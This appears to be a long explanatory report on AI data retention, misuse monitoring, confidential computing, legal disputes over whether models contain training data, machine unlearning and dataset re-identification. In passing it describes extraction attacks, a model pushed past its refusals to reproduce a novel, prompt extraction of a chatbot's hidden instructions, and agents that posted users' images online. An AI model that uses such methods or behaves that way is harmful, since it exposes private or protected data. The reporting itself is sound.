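Anthropic's system also stores prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys and access rules. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the original text in its own storage. Amazon runs the checks for models bought through Amazon Bedrock, and Google runs them for models on its cloud. Pogorelec reports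 that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the text, and that nobody uses it to train models or the classifiers that detect misuse.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, with zero data retention | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud company for Bedrock and Google | The customer | The customer |
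| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can manage their own | The customer | The customer |
| Who reads flagged text | A few approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the provider's staff learn | What the flagged text contains | The category and severity of the alert | Less clearly defined; alerts go to the customer |

Anthropic's announcement is less specific than OpenAI's about what information reaches the company's staff. Anthropic still screens every request as it arrives and enforces its rules, so it must receive some information about violations.

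Both systems have stretched the meaning of "zero data retention", because the customer now has to keep a log of everything even though the provider keeps nothing. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that software can't detect behaviour over time unless something keeps a record of it (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). In his view, the work of investigating has merely moved to the customer. The customer also pays for the storage, needs staff to deal with alerts, and has a new collection of sensitive text that hackers or opposing lawyers might want.

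The arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using its account. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the full alert may go to the people responsible, though OpenAI at least learns that there was an alert. An attacker who spreads requests across several companies' accounts might also escape notice if the software examines each company's storage separately.

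### Nadella's argument that customers pay twice

In July 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a broader complaint about the AI developers. He warned businesses that "you essentially pay for intelligence twice," first with money and then with the know-how they have to reveal to get useful answers. A good prompt often explains how an expert would approach the job. If the law firm tells a model which concessions to offer first in a negotiation, it has written down part of its partners' experience in a form that someone else could use.

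In a television interview later that month, Nadella claimed that any firm without control of this knowledge "will not remain a firm". He advised companies to record how their employees use AI and eventually train their own open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of Business* (Landymore, 2026) describes his plan. Employees would send requests through a gateway, software that passes each request to a suitable model and keeps a copy for the company. The company would also keep its documents and the record of past work separate from any one model, so it could switch models without losing them.

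OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they don't train on business customers' data. Anthropic says it has never done so without explicit permission "and never will". If these statements are true, the strongest version of Nadella's argument fails, because a competitor can't get the firm's negotiating strategy from a model that wasn't trained on it.

Forlini reports that some executives also fear the developers will build products that compete with theirs, and that many security experts think developers could learn how their customers work without training on the text. From the metadata described above, a developer could learn that thousands of law firms were using its model to compare merger agreements, and then sell a tool for that. The firms would have helped create a competitor, even though their secrets stayed private. Supermarkets do much the same when they notice which brands sell well and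 launch their own versions.

Nadella is not a neutral adviser. Microsoft rents out the cloud computers on which many companies would run their open-weight models, as Landymore points out, so it gains if they follow his advice. It would also gain if they ignored him, since it sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. He is also less protective of consumers' data, suggesting in the same interview that people might reasonably give up their data in exchange for a free service.

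Nvidia and Palantir are among the companies restricting their use of advanced models for fear that developers will train on their intellectual property, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a September 2026 report by The Information. Some companies limit which models employees may use and for which tasks, and others have demanded assurances about their data. Tom's Hardware traces the concern to Anthropic's June rule, although Anthropic said it was keeping the data only to detect misuse.

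Nvidia and Palantir know a lot about AI, so their caution deserves some attention, but both could profit from it. Nvidia sells chips to companies that want to run their own models, and Palantir sells software for using AI on private data. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, gave the same warning as Nadella in July. None of these firms has published evidence that a developer broke a promise about training.

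### How a customer could check

Customers cannot inspect a provider's computers, and tests with planted strings are rarely conclusive, so most customers rely on audits and contracts.

In the usual audit, SOC 2 Type II, an accounting firm tests a company's security controls over a period, typically six to twelve months, rather than on a single day. For example, the firm might choose 25 dates at random and ask for evidence that the deletion software ran on each. Anthropic's audit covers security, availability and confidentiality, according to *Claude Enterprise Security 2026*, an unofficial guide. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists the same kind of audit and several international security certificates.

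These audits are good at catching carelessness but much weaker against deliberate deception, because the company describes its own controls and the auditor tests whether it follows that description. An auditor may confirm that API logs are deleted after 30 days without checking whether anyone copied them into a training dataset before then. Audits also don't cover every system a company runs. OpenAI had its certificates by April 2026, and in September it disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online.

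A contract gives the customer a remedy if the provider breaks its promises. Business customers usually sign a data processing agreement, such as OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024), which governs how the provider handles their data. Under European law, a company that processes personal data for a client may use it only as the client instructs. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it takes on full legal responsibility for that use. In the US, the FTC warned in January 2024 that AI companies selling access to models must keep their promises not to train on customers' data. It added that it has made companies delete models built on unlawfully obtained data.

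That is a serious deterrent because leading models are expensive to develop. But a customer has to discover a breach before it can sue, and employees who know about the breach may be a more realistic safeguard than the customer's lawyers. Contracts can also change. Anthropic's June rule showed that a zero-retention agreement might not extend to the next model, and OpenAI's terms explicitly allow it to exclude models.

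### Hardware that can prove what it is running

Companies routinely encrypt data when they store it and send it over the internet, but a computer has to decrypt the data before a model can process it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure. It uses special processors that keep a program's memory encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, so that even an administrator with full control of the machine can't read it.

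The customer also needs to know which program is running, and remote attestation is meant to show this. When the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing even one line of that software produces a completely different fingerprint. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in.

Before sending a contract, the law firm's software requests this signed fingerprint, checks the signature with the manufacturer, and compares the fingerprint with the one published for an approved version. It encrypts the contract only if both checks pass, using a key that works only inside that protected program. If the provider had secretly added code to save prompts, the fingerprint would not match and the software would not send anything.

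Apple introduced a service of this kind in 2024 for requests that its phones couldn't process, and published the software for outsiders to inspect. OpenPCC is an open standard, announced through an industry group called the Cloud Security Alliance, that would let other companies offer something similar. Its designers have released free software that implements it. The standard is also designed to hide who is sending each request.

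The same hardware could support safety monitoring. A provider could run its misuse checks inside the protected program and release only the category of an alert. Customers could then verify what they must take on trust with Private Safety Processing. In its announcement, OpenAI offers storage and keys under the customer's control, but not this kind of verification. The company is interested in the idea, however. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that these methods offer stronger guarantees than policy alone.

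Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including software updates and appeals. Providers often update the software that runs large models, and each update changes the fingerprint, so somebody has to inspect and approve new versions constantly. A matching fingerprint proves only that the server is running a particular program, which could contain a mistake that leaks everything if nobody has checked it carefully. Appeals are awkward because nobody at the provider can read the text to check whether the software was wrong.

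Researchers have also found ways to defeat the hardware. In October 2025 they announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the secret keys that Intel's and AMD's chips use for attestation. Someone with those keys can forge a proof that data is protected when it isn't, and the researchers showed that this could undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips too. The attack requires physical access to the server. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks, and the company running the data centre always has that access. Confidential computing therefore protects better against hackers and curious employees than against a data centre operator determined to cheat.

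Encryption also leaves the size and timing of data packets visible. Chatbots usually send answers a few words at a time, and in 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that an eavesdropper could often use these patterns to identify the topic of an encrypted conversation. A provider can reduce this risk by adding random padding or sending the words in batches.

### Running a model in-house

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't need these promises from an AI developer. Its prompts stay on those machines, and no provider can change the retention rules when releasing a new model. The company can fine-tune the model on its own files and keep the resulting weights, which it usually can't do with a hosted model. This will matter more to firms that want a specialised model as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service.

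The main drawback is that someone has to run it. Rob Gregory, security chief of the cybersecurity firm Optiv, told Forlini, "You're trading control for responsibility". Small models can run on an inexpensive desktop computer, but more capable ones need far more memory. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes, while a typical AI chip of 2023 had 80. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights and can fill a server with eight newer chips. The company would need that server even if its lawyers used it only during office hours, whereas an API customer pays only for what it uses.

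Forlini adds that in some cases companies may have to do without the most advanced abilities in areas such as coding and financial analysis. How much this matters depends on the job. A somewhat older model may sort incoming contracts well enough, and the firm could use a hosted model only for difficult questions that don't mention a client. Employees would then have to judge correctly which questions are safe to send. A gateway can send anything that contains a client's name to the in-house model, but it will miss descriptions that identify a client indirectly.

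Many companies that talk about running their own model would run it on rented cloud computers. They would no longer have to trust the AI developer, but they would still rely on Microsoft, Amazon or Google, whose staff control the machines, in much the same way as before. They would therefore have to consider the same contracts, audits and hardware protections.

A company that runs a model on its own hardware can still leak data from one employee to another. If a law firm trains a single model on every client's contracts, a lawyer working for one client might get it to repeat terms from a rival's deal, which the firm's confidentiality rules forbid. It is safer to leave the contracts out of the training data, store them in a document system with separate permissions for each client, and let the model read only what the lawyer asking the question may see.

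## Whether the law treats a trained model as containing its data

Suppose a former client tells the law firm from earlier sections to delete every contract that names its directors. The firm can erase the files, but it has already trained its drafting assistant on them. It may have to change or delete the assistant too if the law treats the assistant as containing the contracts. If the law treats the weights as mere statistics, the firm has to deal only with the files and the assistant's output.

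In privacy law, the question is whether a model holds personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. In copyright law, it is whether the model holds a copy of a work. If a model holds a copy of a novel, the developer may need a licence for the model itself, even if a filter stops it from ever quoting the book. The two answers can differ for the same model. A memorized phone number is personal data but can't be copyrighted, while a memorized song lyric is usually copyrighted but not personal data.

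### Hamburg's view and the European test

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published in July 2024 by a German regulator, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, takes the position that a language model stores no personal data. On that view, keeping a model on a server is not "processing" under the GDPR, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Published HmbBfDI position*. People can still ask for access, correction or deletion, but only for the system's inputs and outputs. The regulator added that a company may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it.

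Hamburg reasoned that software splits a name into tokens, and that training records how tokens tend to follow each other across billions of sentences. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes its conclusion that what remains after training "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". Hamburg also doubted that extraction attacks were practical enough to matter legally.

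Splitting text into pieces doesn't prevent anyone from putting it back together, which weakens the argument that a trained model doesn't contain its data. A compressed file has no readable names in it either, but they can be recovered. The attack on ChatGPT recovered the contact details of dozens of people for about $200, a small expense for a determined attacker.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so whether a model holds personal data depends on which prompts people are reasonably likely to use. For example, anyone might ask a chatbot who heads the Swiss data protection authority, but only someone attacking the model is likely to type the exact 50 tokens that precede a stranger's phone number in an old email.

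In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national privacy regulators agree common positions, said in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" and that regulators should judge each one separately. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data from queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

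Selling a model only through an API reduces the likelihood that someone will obtain training data by querying it, because the provider can filter answers and limit queries. It does less to reduce the likelihood that someone will extract the data directly from the model, because the developer has the weights, and so would anyone who stole them.

IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that a developer has to prove with evidence that its model is anonymous. The EDPB's opinion mentions differential privacy as a relevant safeguard and lists attacks to test, including membership inference, so testing only whether the finished chatbot repeats text would not be enough. A model fine-tuned for three passes on a hospital's letters would probably not count as anonymous, because researchers recovered a third or more of the phone numbers in emails that their models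 had seen only once per pass.

The opinion gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and the choice of threshold matters. If one answer in a billion reveals a private phone number, a customer who sends a thousand requests will almost certainly never see one, but a service that answers a billion requests a day will reveal about one a day.

### How regulators use the test

So far regulators have applied the opinion mostly through guidance. In July 2025 the French authority, CNIL, published a method for deciding whether the GDPR covers a model. CNIL tells developers to document their analysis and to attack their own models. It also accepts that a provider can put strong filters around a model containing personal data so that people using the complete system don't process any. The GDPR could therefore cover the weights on the developer's computers but not a customer's use of the same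 weights through a cloud API. Germany's federal authority, BfDI, asked for comments by the end of August 2025 in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*.

A change to the definition of personal data could alter the results. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data is not automatically personal data for a recipient who can't work out whose it is. The case concerned comments that an EU agency had passed to the accountants Deloitte under code numbers. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed two months later, would write a similar rule into the GDPR. Under that rule, information would not be personal data for a company that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another company could.

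Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the list matching codes to names, and fine-tunes a hosted model on the records. If the model memorizes "patient 4471" and a rare diagnosis, the hospital can identify the patient, but the cloud company probably can't. Under the proposed definition of personal data, the same weights could contain personal data for the hospital but not for the cloud company. The definition would make little difference to a memorized name and phone number, which identify someone to any reader. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the definition because they thought it would narrow the GDPR's protection too far.

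### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on, and reached opposite conclusions.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Munich Regional Court, 11 November 2025 | High Court, London, 4 November 2025 |
| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion, an image generator |
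| Works | Lyrics of nine German songs | Getty's photographs |
| Claimant's argument | The models memorized the lyrics and repeat them | Making the model would have been infringement if done in the UK |
| Is the model a copy? | Yes, of these lyrics | No |
| Appeal | Pending at the Higher Regional Court, Munich | At the Court of Appeal in 2026 |

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, alleged that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of songs including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken" almost word for word, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. OpenAI replied that its models don't store any particular text and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

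The Munich court found that the model contained the song lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction, separate from the one in ChatGPT's answers. According to the law firm CMS, it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many weights, because the model could output them in recognisable form. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the judges relied partly on evidence that the probabilities of the correct tokens were "often close to 100%".

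Such figures are persuasive because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long text by guessing. A model that gives each token of a 300-token lyric a probability of 99.9% will reproduce the whole lyric about 74% of the time. If it gave each token 20%, which would be good guessing, the chance would be less than one in 10<sup>200</sup>.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU copyright law for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. The court held that the exception covers compiling a training dataset but not the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). A lyric that stays in the weights after the analysis no longer serves that analysis. GEMA won most of what it asked for, including damages.

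During its London trial against Stability AI, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produced. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". For this claim, Getty did not have to show that Stability had made anything in the UK, but it did have to show that the model was both an "article" and an infringing copy.

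The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must contain a copy, and that the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", in a passage reproduced by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Mills & Reeve, a British law firm, points out that on this reasoning a model can produce pictures nearly identical to its training pictures without storing them.

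The two claimants had argued different things, so the judgment contradicts Munich less than it seems to. GEMA showed the judges recognisable lyrics from the models. Getty argued that it was enough for the weights to result from training on its photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*), so the judgment did not test whether the model had memorized particular pictures. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini prompted an early version of Stable Diffusion with the captions of 350,000 frequently repeated training images, generating 500 pictures for each. They found only about a hundred near-copies, but a photographer who could show that one of them copied her picture would have a stronger case than Getty did.

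Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she called the point novel and said that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A win for Getty might not apply to cloud services. Only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brought weights into Britain. The web version ran on servers abroad, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) thinks it would presumably escape liability for importing a copy. The Munich order is also limited by location. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the order forbids OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. A provider could try to comply by running the model from another country, but that would not excuse it for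 sending the lyrics to German users.

### Later cases

The Munich court repeated its view on 31 July 2026 in a case about Suno, an American service that generates songs. It found that Suno's model had memorized songs by GEMA's members, and compared this to a JPEG or MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). An MP3 file discards some of the sound but is still accepted as a copy of the song. The comparison fits songs that a model can play back, but it doesn't help decide whether the model contains the millions that it can't. The judges also heard about academic research on extracting training data. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that they barred outputs that closely imitate six songs, and that Suno has to pay damages. Both rulings came from the same regional court, so the second adds little assurance that higher courts will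 agree.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole Union, but its first case on generative AI may not. In that case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the use of its articles by the Gemini chatbot. At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google accepted that models might memorize text. Google's lawyer said nobody could rule this out completely, but there was no evidence that it had happened with these articles, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

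The court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave his opinion, which does not bind the judges, on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the court refuse to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) discusses the trained model anyway, but warns that some of his views on such hypothetical questions are provisional.

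American courts have rejected the argument that a model infringes copyright merely because its developer trained it on protected works. They have not yet decided whether a model that memorized a work is a copy of it. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper predict that courts will find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI developers in several of the copyright lawsuits, though the prediction doesn't obviously favour them.

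Under that test, the answer would vary by book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced about 70% of the first Harry Potter novel on request, so they would probably count as containing it. Neither would count as containing *Catch-22*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more of the Harry Potter novel, but only after many attempts to get past its refusals, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as straightforward.

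All these rulings settle what particular companies owe for particular works. GEMA's victory doesn't establish that GPT-4 contains any songs beyond the nine in the case, or that GPT-6 Astra contains any of those nine. It also offers little help to people whose data has never been public. GEMA knew which lyrics to ask for and could compare the output with the published words. A patient whose discharge letter was used in training usually can't show a judge similar evidence unless the developer has to open its records.

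### Orders to delete a model

If a company trained a model on data it should not have had, the most drastic remedy is to make it destroy the model. The FTC first ordered this in 2019, when it told the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete Facebook users' data and any algorithms derived from it. Several companies have since accepted similar terms:

| Company | Year | Data | What the company had to delete besides the data |
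|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app | 2021 | Users' photographs | Face recognition models built with them |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Details of children under 13 | Algorithms derived from them |
| Ring, a maker of home cameras | 2023 | Customers' videos that staff had viewed unlawfully | Models and algorithms derived from them |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Images of shoppers' faces | Models and algorithms derived from them |

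The FTC only had to show that the company had built these models with the data, not that any of them could reproduce a photograph or a child's weight. Such an order avoids the dispute over what a model contains and would work even against a model whose training data nobody could extract.

But these were specialised models, which the companies could replace or do without. Destroying a leading language model would waste hundreds of millions of dollars of computation and cut off every business that depends on it. Opinion 28/2024 says that European regulators may order a developer to erase a model only if erasing the unlawfully used part of the dataset isn't possible and the order is proportionate. It adds that if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not stop anyone from using it. The result of the anonymity test can therefore determine whether a regulator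 has grounds to act against the model.

Private lawsuits have so far had milder consequences for models. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It had to destroy the downloaded files, but it kept the models.

Deleting data from a small fine-tuned model is practical. The law firm could remove the former client's contracts from its 20,000 files and fine-tune the base model again, perhaps in a few hours. If it uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it must retrain before the service stops taking new jobs in January 2027. After that, it would have to delete the whole assistant or find another host.

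### Blocking the output

Filtering a model's output costs much less than retraining the model. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier claimed falsely that he had been sentenced to prison. The filter blocked the false claim without changing the model's weights, but it also kept ChatGPT from discussing anyone else named Brian Hood.

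Whether filtering a model's outputs is enough depends on which law applies. A filter that reliably blocks a person's details makes it less likely that anyone will obtain them through queries, which counts in the provider's favour under the EDPB's test. Under the Munich ruling, a lyric in the weights is itself a reproduction, so blocking it from answers would address the infringement in the outputs but not the one in the weights.

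### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in the training data. The ideal result is the model the developer would have got by retraining without them. That model may still be able to produce the removed text. In the first section's example, the base model gave the standard governing-law clause a probability of 40%, and training on the firm's contracts raised it to 44%. Successful unlearning would bring it back to about 40%. If the developer forced it down to 1%, anyone who checked could tell that somebody had asked for the clause to be removed.

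Developers can prepare for deletion before they train. In a method called SISA, published in 2019, the developer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines the models' answers. If the law firm split its 20,000 contracts into 20 parts, it could completely remove a contract's influence by retraining only one of the 20 models without it. But each model would learn from only 1,000 contracts and would probably draft worse than one trained on them all. The firm would also have to run 20 models for every answer.

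For a model that already exists, researchers usually try to reverse the training. Ordinary training reduces the model's error on a text, *L*, which is the average of −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right token. Unlearning adjusts the weights to reduce

*L*(text to keep) − λ · *L*(text to forget)

The minus sign makes training raise the model's error on the text to be forgotten, while the first term preserves the model's performance on everything else. λ sets the balance between them. Because the error on the forgotten text can grow without limit, too many training steps will ruin the model. Newer methods either weaken the second term's effect once that error is high enough or scramble the model's internal signals when the subject comes up.

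These methods take hours, whereas retraining a large model takes weeks or months. They provide no proof that the information is gone, so researchers have to test whether it is.

### Tests of whether the data is gone

In *MUSE* (2024), Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on language models with seven billion weights, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods at least partly stopped the models from repeating the text. But with all except one, membership inference could still identify the texts the models had been trained to forget, sometimes because the models had become unusually bad at predicting them. The methods also often made the models worse at other tasks, and they worked poorly for a series of deletion requests, which a large provider would have to expect every day.

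Other experiments suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, even though the facts were unrelated and retraining on some could not have taught it the others. To do this, an attacker needs the weights or a fine-tuning service, which ordinary API customers don't have.

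A provider can also undo unlearning by accident. Providers often round a model's weights to fewer digits, a process called quantization, to make it cheaper to run. Unlearning tends to change each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase many of those changes. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After rounding to four bits per weight, they retained 83%. A company that tested the full version but sold access to the rounded one could therefore wrongly, though in good faith, tell a regulator that it had removed a person's data.

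Even complete retraining can expose a deleted record if an attacker has access to the model from before the deletion. In 2025 Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues compared the old and new models' token probabilities to find text that had become less likely, and used the difference to guide extraction. In some tests this doubled the amount of deleted text they recovered. Providers commonly keep older versions available for months so that customers' software doesn't break. If the law firm retrained its assistant without the former client's contracts, it would need to shut down the old version on the same day.

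## Releasing or disclosing training datasets

When a developer says it has removed someone's data, outsiders usually can't check, because only the developer can search the dataset. If the developer published the dataset, anyone could check. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training datasets for its OLMo models.

Publishing a training dataset also lets outsiders find faults that its creators missed. In December 2023, Stanford researchers confirmed that LAION-5B, a public list of image links used to train Stable Diffusion, linked to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German group that made the list, took it down and released a cleaned version in 2024.

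Commercial developers still have strong reasons to keep their training data secret. Releasing it would give rivals the results of expensive selection and filtering for free, and a licence to train on a newspaper's archive doesn't normally include permission to republish it. Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. In February 2023 Meta named Books3 among the training data for its first LLaMA model. Three authors sued that July and used Meta's paper as evidence. Later that month Meta released Llama 2 without naming its training datasets in the accompanying paper.

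Data from users raises a further problem, because taking out their names does not make it safe to publish.

### Two releases that identified people

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers to use. It had replaced each customer's name with a number, but it used the same number for all of that person's searches. Customer 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people named Arnold. Two reporters at The New York Times traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed they were hers. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it.

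Two months later, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each record listed the films a subscriber had rated, with the star ratings and dates but not the subscriber's name. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that an attacker who knows only a little about a subscriber can find that person's record.

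The attacker knows a few films that a person has rated, with approximate scores and dates, perhaps from a chat at work. Software compares these with every record and gives unusual films more weight, using 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The software gives no answer unless the best match scores well above the second best, which avoids many false identifications.

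The method could pick out 99% of the records from eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. A comparison with public reviews by about 50 users of the Internet Movie Database identified two of them in the dataset with very high confidence. Two out of 50 is not a meaningful success rate, because Netflix had released only part of its data and most of the 50 were probably not in it. The two matches revealed ratings that the users had never made public, including some that suggested their politics. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the FTC.

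People could be identified from both datasets because hardly any two people make the same combination of choices. Chats reveal even more, since people describe their jobs, towns and illnesses in their own words. A company could avoid AOL's mistake by releasing each conversation separately, without a number linking it to the user's others, but one long conversation may be enough to identify someone. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. The participants had agreed to publication, and Anthropic had removed identifying details. A month later the researcher Tianshi Li reported that ordinary AI models with web search had linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work. Li's attack needed little more than a chatbot subscription, whereas Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design an algorithm and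 find a matching database.

### Trade secrets and public APIs

A developer that keeps its dataset secret can seek trade secret protection for it. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if other people don't generally know it, it has economic value because they don't, and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A training corpus can qualify even if every page in it is public, because the selection of pages may be secret. The AI company xAI argued in its complaint in *xAI v. Bonta* that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Simpson, 2026).

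Offering a model through an API doesn't by itself give up trade secret protection for the training data. A manufacturer loses secrecy in anything that buyers can learn by taking its product apart, but API customers receive only the model's answers. Access controls, contract terms and monitoring help show that the developer took reasonable measures to keep the data secret. The developer's position is weaker for any passage that the model will repeat to anyone who asks, and would be weaker still if the developer had known about an extraction attack and failed to block it.

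A US case about an insurance database is a useful comparison. Compulife sold software that compared life insurance prices, and its public website gave free quotes calculated from a secret database. A hacker working for competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of these quotes. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that taking enough quotes could amount to misappropriating the database, even though each quote was freely available. In 2024 the same court upheld a judgment for Compulife.

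The law firm from earlier sections could make a similar argument if a rival used thousands of automated prompts to recover its contracts. A developer would have a weaker complaint about the text that researchers extracted from ChatGPT, because most of what the researchers could confirm as training data was already on the web. The developer would have to show that the extracted passages revealed something secret, such as its selection of sources.

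The rival's legal position also depends on how it got access. Federal law lists misrepresentation, theft and breach of a duty of secrecy among the "improper means" of acquiring a secret, but expressly permits reverse engineering (working out how something was made by studying it). A rival that asks ordinary questions from an honest account therefore has a fairly good defence, but one that opens accounts under false names does not. Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using such false accounts to distil its models.

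Trade secret law is hard to apply when an honest customer breaks a contract term forbidding extraction. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel*, a federal court in California held in 2012 that reverse engineering software in breach of its licence was not an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. The seller could sue the customer for breach of contract but not for trade secret theft, and it would have no contract claim against anyone who hadn't agreed to the licence. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive gives contracts more weight, because it generally treats studying a lawfully acquired product as legitimate unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

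Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to AI models. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, accused a competitor of signing in with a doctor's credentials and using trick prompts to obtain the chatbot's hidden instructions. The allegations do not concern training data. In a more traditional dispute, xAI accused OpenAI of getting its secrets from former xAI employees. That case ended in June 2026, when the judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

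### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) make developers describe their training data without requiring them to publish it. The AI Act requires the public summaries mentioned in the first section, and AB 2013 requires documentation on the developer's website. The table compares the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) with the California statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*.

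| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type, such as text or images | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Websites crawled | Names of the top 10% of domains by amount of content; less for small firms | No specific rule; "sources or owners" of datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for what types of content | Whether it bought or licensed datasets |
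| Other private datasets | Named only if already publicly known | No separate rule |
| People's data | Whether it used data from its users, and from which services | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| AI-generated data | Names of the general-purpose models that produced it | Whether it used any |
| List of individual works | Not required | Not required |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the statute itself |

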